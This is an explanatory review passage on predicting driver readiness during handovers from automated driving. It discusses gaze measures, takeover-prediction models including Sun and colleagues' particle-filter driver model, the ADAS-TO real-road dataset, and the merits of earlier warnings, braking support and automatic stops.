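Dispersion, the standard deviation of gaze direction from side to side or up and down, is one way to summarise gaze before a takeover. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, measured it in 60 drivers using a simulated Level 2 system. Artificial fog partly or completely hid the road from three of the four groups, and one of these three also had another task.

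Louw's thesis, which includes this experiment, reports that drivers generally looked around more widely the more the researchers cut them off from driving. But these differences disappeared within three seconds of the fog clearing or the task ending, often before drivers took over. In critical events, drivers who had been more cut off took longer to resume control, but then controlled the car no worse than the others. How widely drivers looked around during automation was therefore a better guide to takeover time than to takeover quality.

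Drivers can also look in the same places but know different things. In the Delft experiment, people were still improving their count of six cars after three seconds. Dispersion does not show where a driver is looking, so someone alternating between the road and a phone can have the same dispersion as someone checking both mirrors.

McDonald's team examined drivers' last glance away from the road before the emergency in 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large US study of everyday manual driving. They measured how long each glance lasted and its eccentricity, the angle between where the driver looked and straight ahead. A machine-learning model then predicted whether the driver only braked or also steered.

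The model was right 96 per cent of the time, but always answering "only braked" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because 249 drivers only braked. The researchers balanced the data by duplicating the rarer cases in which drivers steered. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 145 cases, about half of them with steering, but there were only 37 steering cases before duplication. The test set must therefore contain copies, and the model had probably seen many of the same cases in training.

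Time to collision contributed most to the prediction. Removing one of the two time-to-collision measures reduced accuracy by 18 or 19 percentage points, while removing either the length or the eccentricity of the last glance (its angle from the road ahead) reduced it by about 8. Some glances far from the road ahead were probably blind-spot checks before steering, so a large angle is not always a bad sign. The model predicts which manoeuvre a driver chose but not whether it succeeded.

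A system with in-car cameras could combine such measures into a readiness score. Lu and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system should estimate the driver's level of awareness instead of classing the driver as attentive or inattentive. They propose fixations per second as a possible measure, but the paper does not test this. The measure would also have to account for where the fixations fall, since a driver can make many fixations while reading a phone.

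More elaborate systems add other data. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, by Jian Sun and colleagues, a neural network called DeepTake predicted whether drivers intended to take over, when they would do so and how well, with best accuracies of 83 to 96 per cent. Its designers include Pakdamanian and Baee, who also worked on MEDIRL.

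Sun and colleagues also cite a weaker result from a 2020 study by Du and others, which used several physiological and contextual measures to predict from three seconds of data whether a takeover would be good or bad. The predictions reached an F1 score of 64 per cent. This score combines precision (the share of predicted bad takeovers that were bad) and recall (the share of bad takeovers that the system found). If both were 64 per cent, the system would miss 36 of every 100 bad takeovers, and 36 of every 100 warnings would be false.

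Even a score of 64 per cent may overstate its usefulness. If half the takeovers were bad, a program that labelled them all bad would have 50 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall for bad takeovers, giving an F1 score of 67 per cent. How good 64 per cent is depends on how common bad takeovers were and how the researchers averaged the scores. It also cannot be compared directly with DeepTake's accuracy, which is a different measure on different data.

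### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Some drivers look at a hazard and still do not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. For 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

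Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 28 per cent of drivers still crashed while looking at the object. Some said afterwards that they had not realised they needed to act, or had assumed the car could handle the situation. A few may have thought it was safe to hit the bag, but that would not explain a collision with the stationary car.

The drivers seem to have noticed the object but expected the automation to deal with it, which is different from looking without seeing. Gaze measurement would show a driver watching the hazard, and a model of attentive gaze such as MEDIRL would probably rate her highly. One possible explanation, based on the evidence model, is that a driver who expects the car to brake late may be less surprised to see the obstacle growing in her view, and so take longer to reach the threshold for braking.

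Sun and colleagues cite this study and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) as evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel are only weakly related to a safe takeover. Gaze is more useful for identifying a driver who isn't ready to take over, since someone who has not looked up for ten seconds is unlikely to know that a car ahead has just stopped.

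### Inferring the driver's state from how she drives

Sun and colleagues built a model that starts when the driver takes over and uses her first movements to estimate how well she is perceiving and reacting. It then predicts whether she will crash in the next three seconds. The model does not use gaze to make its predictions.

The simulated driver has three human limitations. One is perceptual noise, which makes her judgement of distance less exact for vehicles further away. At distance *r*, the standard deviation of the error is

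*σ*(*r*) = √(*σ*₀² + (*kr*)²), up to a maximum of *σ*ₘₐₓ

The team chose *k* so that the error reaches its maximum at 150 metres. If *σ*₀ is 0.5 metres and *σ*ₘₐₓ is 3 metres, the typical error is 1.1 metres at a distance of 50 metres, rising to 2 metres at a distance of 100 metres. The simulated driver combines successive observations, so it does not rely on one bad estimate.

The next limitation is looming aversion, a tendency to treat a fast-growing object as an urgent threat. While the gap is closing, the model loses

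*c* · tanh(1 / time to collision)

points every 0.1 seconds. The function tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1. With *c* set to 5, the driver loses 1.1 points per step when a stopped car is 150 metres away at 33 m/s, and 2 points at 78 metres. A larger *c* produces a driver who brakes earlier. The model also loses 8 points for a crash and gains 100 for reaching its destination.

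Every action takes effect after a delay of up to two seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during a one-second delay.

The team trained the simulated driver by reinforcement learning on a straight motorway, first without the limitations and then with limitations whose values changed at random every half second. The network receives these values as inputs, so a single network can imitate a driver who sees well and reacts quickly or one who is slow and uncertain.

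To find the values that suit a real driver, the program uses a particle filter, which tests many guesses at once. It keeps 20 guesses, each a combination of *σ*₀, *σ*ₘₐₓ, *c* and the delay, and repeats these steps as the takeover continues:

1. It changes each guess slightly at random, because the driver's state may have changed.
2. It simulates the last half second of driving with each guess.
3. It compares each simulation with what the car did, and gives more weight to the guesses that came closest.
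4. If a few guesses have most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones.
5. It averages the guesses by weight and uses the result to simulate the next three seconds.

With only three guesses, the delays might be 1, 0.6 and 0.2 seconds. If the driver has not braked yet, the longest delay fits best, and the weights might become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimated delay is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8 seconds.

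### Testing the model on 41 drivers

The test took place in a simulator with a full car cabin. The 41 participants were 23 years old on average and came from a local university. In each takeover, the car was approaching roadworks at 100 km/h, and the driver had to brake and move one lane to the right. Takeover requests came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the roadworks. Before each request, participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book.

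Each person took over 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers. The paper's figures imply about 349 collisions, or more than a quarter of the total. The team tested the model on 200 of these and compared it with two simpler methods. One used the same kind of simulated driver without human limitations, and the other assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction.

| Warning before the collision | Adaptive model | Driver without limitations | Constant speed and direction |
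|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 second | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 seconds | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

In one example, a driver braked about a second after the request, then changed lanes into the path of a vehicle coming from behind. The adaptive model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds in advance, 0.8 seconds earlier than the version without limitations. The adaptive model's estimates of perceptual noise and delay began to rise at about the same time.

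However, all 200 test cases ended in a collision, so the test could not measure false alarms. A program that always predicted a crash would have scored 100 per cent in every row. As with inattention, false alarms could outnumber correct warnings on real roads, where crashes are rare. If the model gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe takeovers and one takeover in 1,000 led to a crash, fewer than one warning in 100 would be right.

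Sun and colleagues used eye tracking to check whether the inferred states were real. They marked the periods when a driver's estimated perceptual noise was unusually high and checked whether the driver's gaze was also very scattered, very concentrated or unsteady. In a typical takeover, all of the high-noise periods overlapped with unusual gaze, and the average overlap across takeovers was above 75 per cent. The team compared looming aversion with fast eye movements and sudden changes in pupil size, and found an average overlap of about 66 per cent.

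Many of these matches would occur by chance, because the rule for scattered or concentrated gaze alone marks at least 35 per cent of all frames as unusual, and even the slightest overlap counted as a match. The paper does not calculate how many. About half of the periods of unusual gaze also had no matching rise in estimated noise. The model may be tracking something real about the driver, but this comparison does not show how much.

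The model requires data on the driver's actions, so it also cannot be used to decide whether a car should hand over control. It could only help the car decide whether to step in afterwards.

### What happens in real takeovers

Wang and Zhou's dataset ADAS-TO contains 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording includes video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before the automation switched off and the ten seconds after. The recordings came from the Tampa area of Florida and from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. In about two-thirds of the recordings, the car's own system drove and openpilot only recorded.

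Wang and Zhou studied 6,206 takeovers, excluding those that were simply the start of a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off. They typically did so only 0.08 seconds before, so the finding reflects how the systems switch off more than how well drivers anticipate danger.

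The danger often grew after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five.

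A shrinking margin does not necessarily mean a poor takeover. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how hard the car brakes relative to the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + *sb* / *c*²

In the earlier example, the gap is 150 metres and the closing speed is 33 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car with 41 metres to spare, but time to collision would at first fall by about 0.3 seconds every second. It would rise immediately only if the driver braked harder than 7.3 m/s², twice the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. The recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on.

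Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to how drivers brake after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × looming

Here *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, *s* is the gap in metres, and braking is in m/s². The full version adds a delay of about a third of a second. In the stopped-car example, it gives 3.1 m/s² at 150 metres and 6.9 m/s² at 78 metres, nearly the 7 m/s² the driver would need there. A driver who followed it from 150 metres would have slowed down before reaching 78 metres. But the formula comes from drivers following moving traffic, so its predictions are less certain for a stationary car approached at motorway speed.

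The team also used the formula to help predict when drivers take over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automation let the gap close faster than a typical driver would. Adding this difference raised the prediction's AUC only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance.

ADAS-TO does not record the driver's gaze, so it cannot show whether the drivers whose margins shrank the most had just looked up from a phone or had been watching the vehicle ahead all along. Adding a driver-facing camera to recordings like these would make it possible to test readiness scores on safety-critical takeovers.

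### Using a readiness estimate

If a car estimates that its driver is not ready, it could issue the takeover request earlier, give a more specific warning, help with braking or stop by itself.

An earlier request has good general support, because drivers with more time crash less. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra second of warning adds only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time, so two extra seconds would give a driver about 1.5 seconds more to deal with the hazard. However, the supporting experiments varied the timing for everyone rather than adjusting it to each driver's readiness. An earlier request would also help only when the car can predict the problem, as it can with the end of a motorway but not with a stalled car hidden behind the vehicle ahead.

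There is less evidence for specific warnings. Half of the request types in Sun's experiment included details, such as "Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you." The paper reports how the type of request affected the match between the model and the eye tracking, but not how it affected collisions. Louw recommends showing information near the centre of the road, which would avoid drawing the driver's eyes down to a screen, as the takeover messages in Cai's simulator did. A warning that points out the obstacle would add little for drivers like those on Victor's test track, who were already looking at it but needed to know that the car would not brake.

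Braking support has the strongest case. Suppose the driver in the example starts braking after 1.5 seconds, but only at 4 m/s². She would hit the stopped car at about 61 km/h. If her car increased the braking to 7 m/s² half a second after she started, it would stop with about 16 metres to spare. Many cars can already strengthen a driver's braking when it is too weak. Wang and Zhou argue that cars should keep checking whether this help is needed as the driver responds, and they warn against using a fixed delay or a falling time to collision as the trigger.

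The car mainly needs the gap, the speeds and the pressure on the brake pedal to decide whether to help. A readiness estimate could justify helping sooner, but the support would work without one. The support still depends on detecting the obstacle. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. The recorded data showed that vehicle late, inaccurately or not at all in about 30 per cent of them. In those cases, braking support that used the same data might fail along with the automation.

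A safe stop does not depend on the driver, but the car has to begin it early. Slowing from 33 m/s at a moderate 3 m/s² takes 11 seconds and about 180 metres, so in the example 150 metres would already be too late to start. Zhang's meta-analysis, Sun's experiment and ADAS-TO all concern drivers who took over, so they do not test what happens when a car stops instead. Stopping in a live motorway lane also creates a new hazard, like the stationary cars in the two BlueCruise crashes. A readiness estimate would be most useful here if it let the car recognise an unresponsive driver soon enough to reach the hard shoulder.
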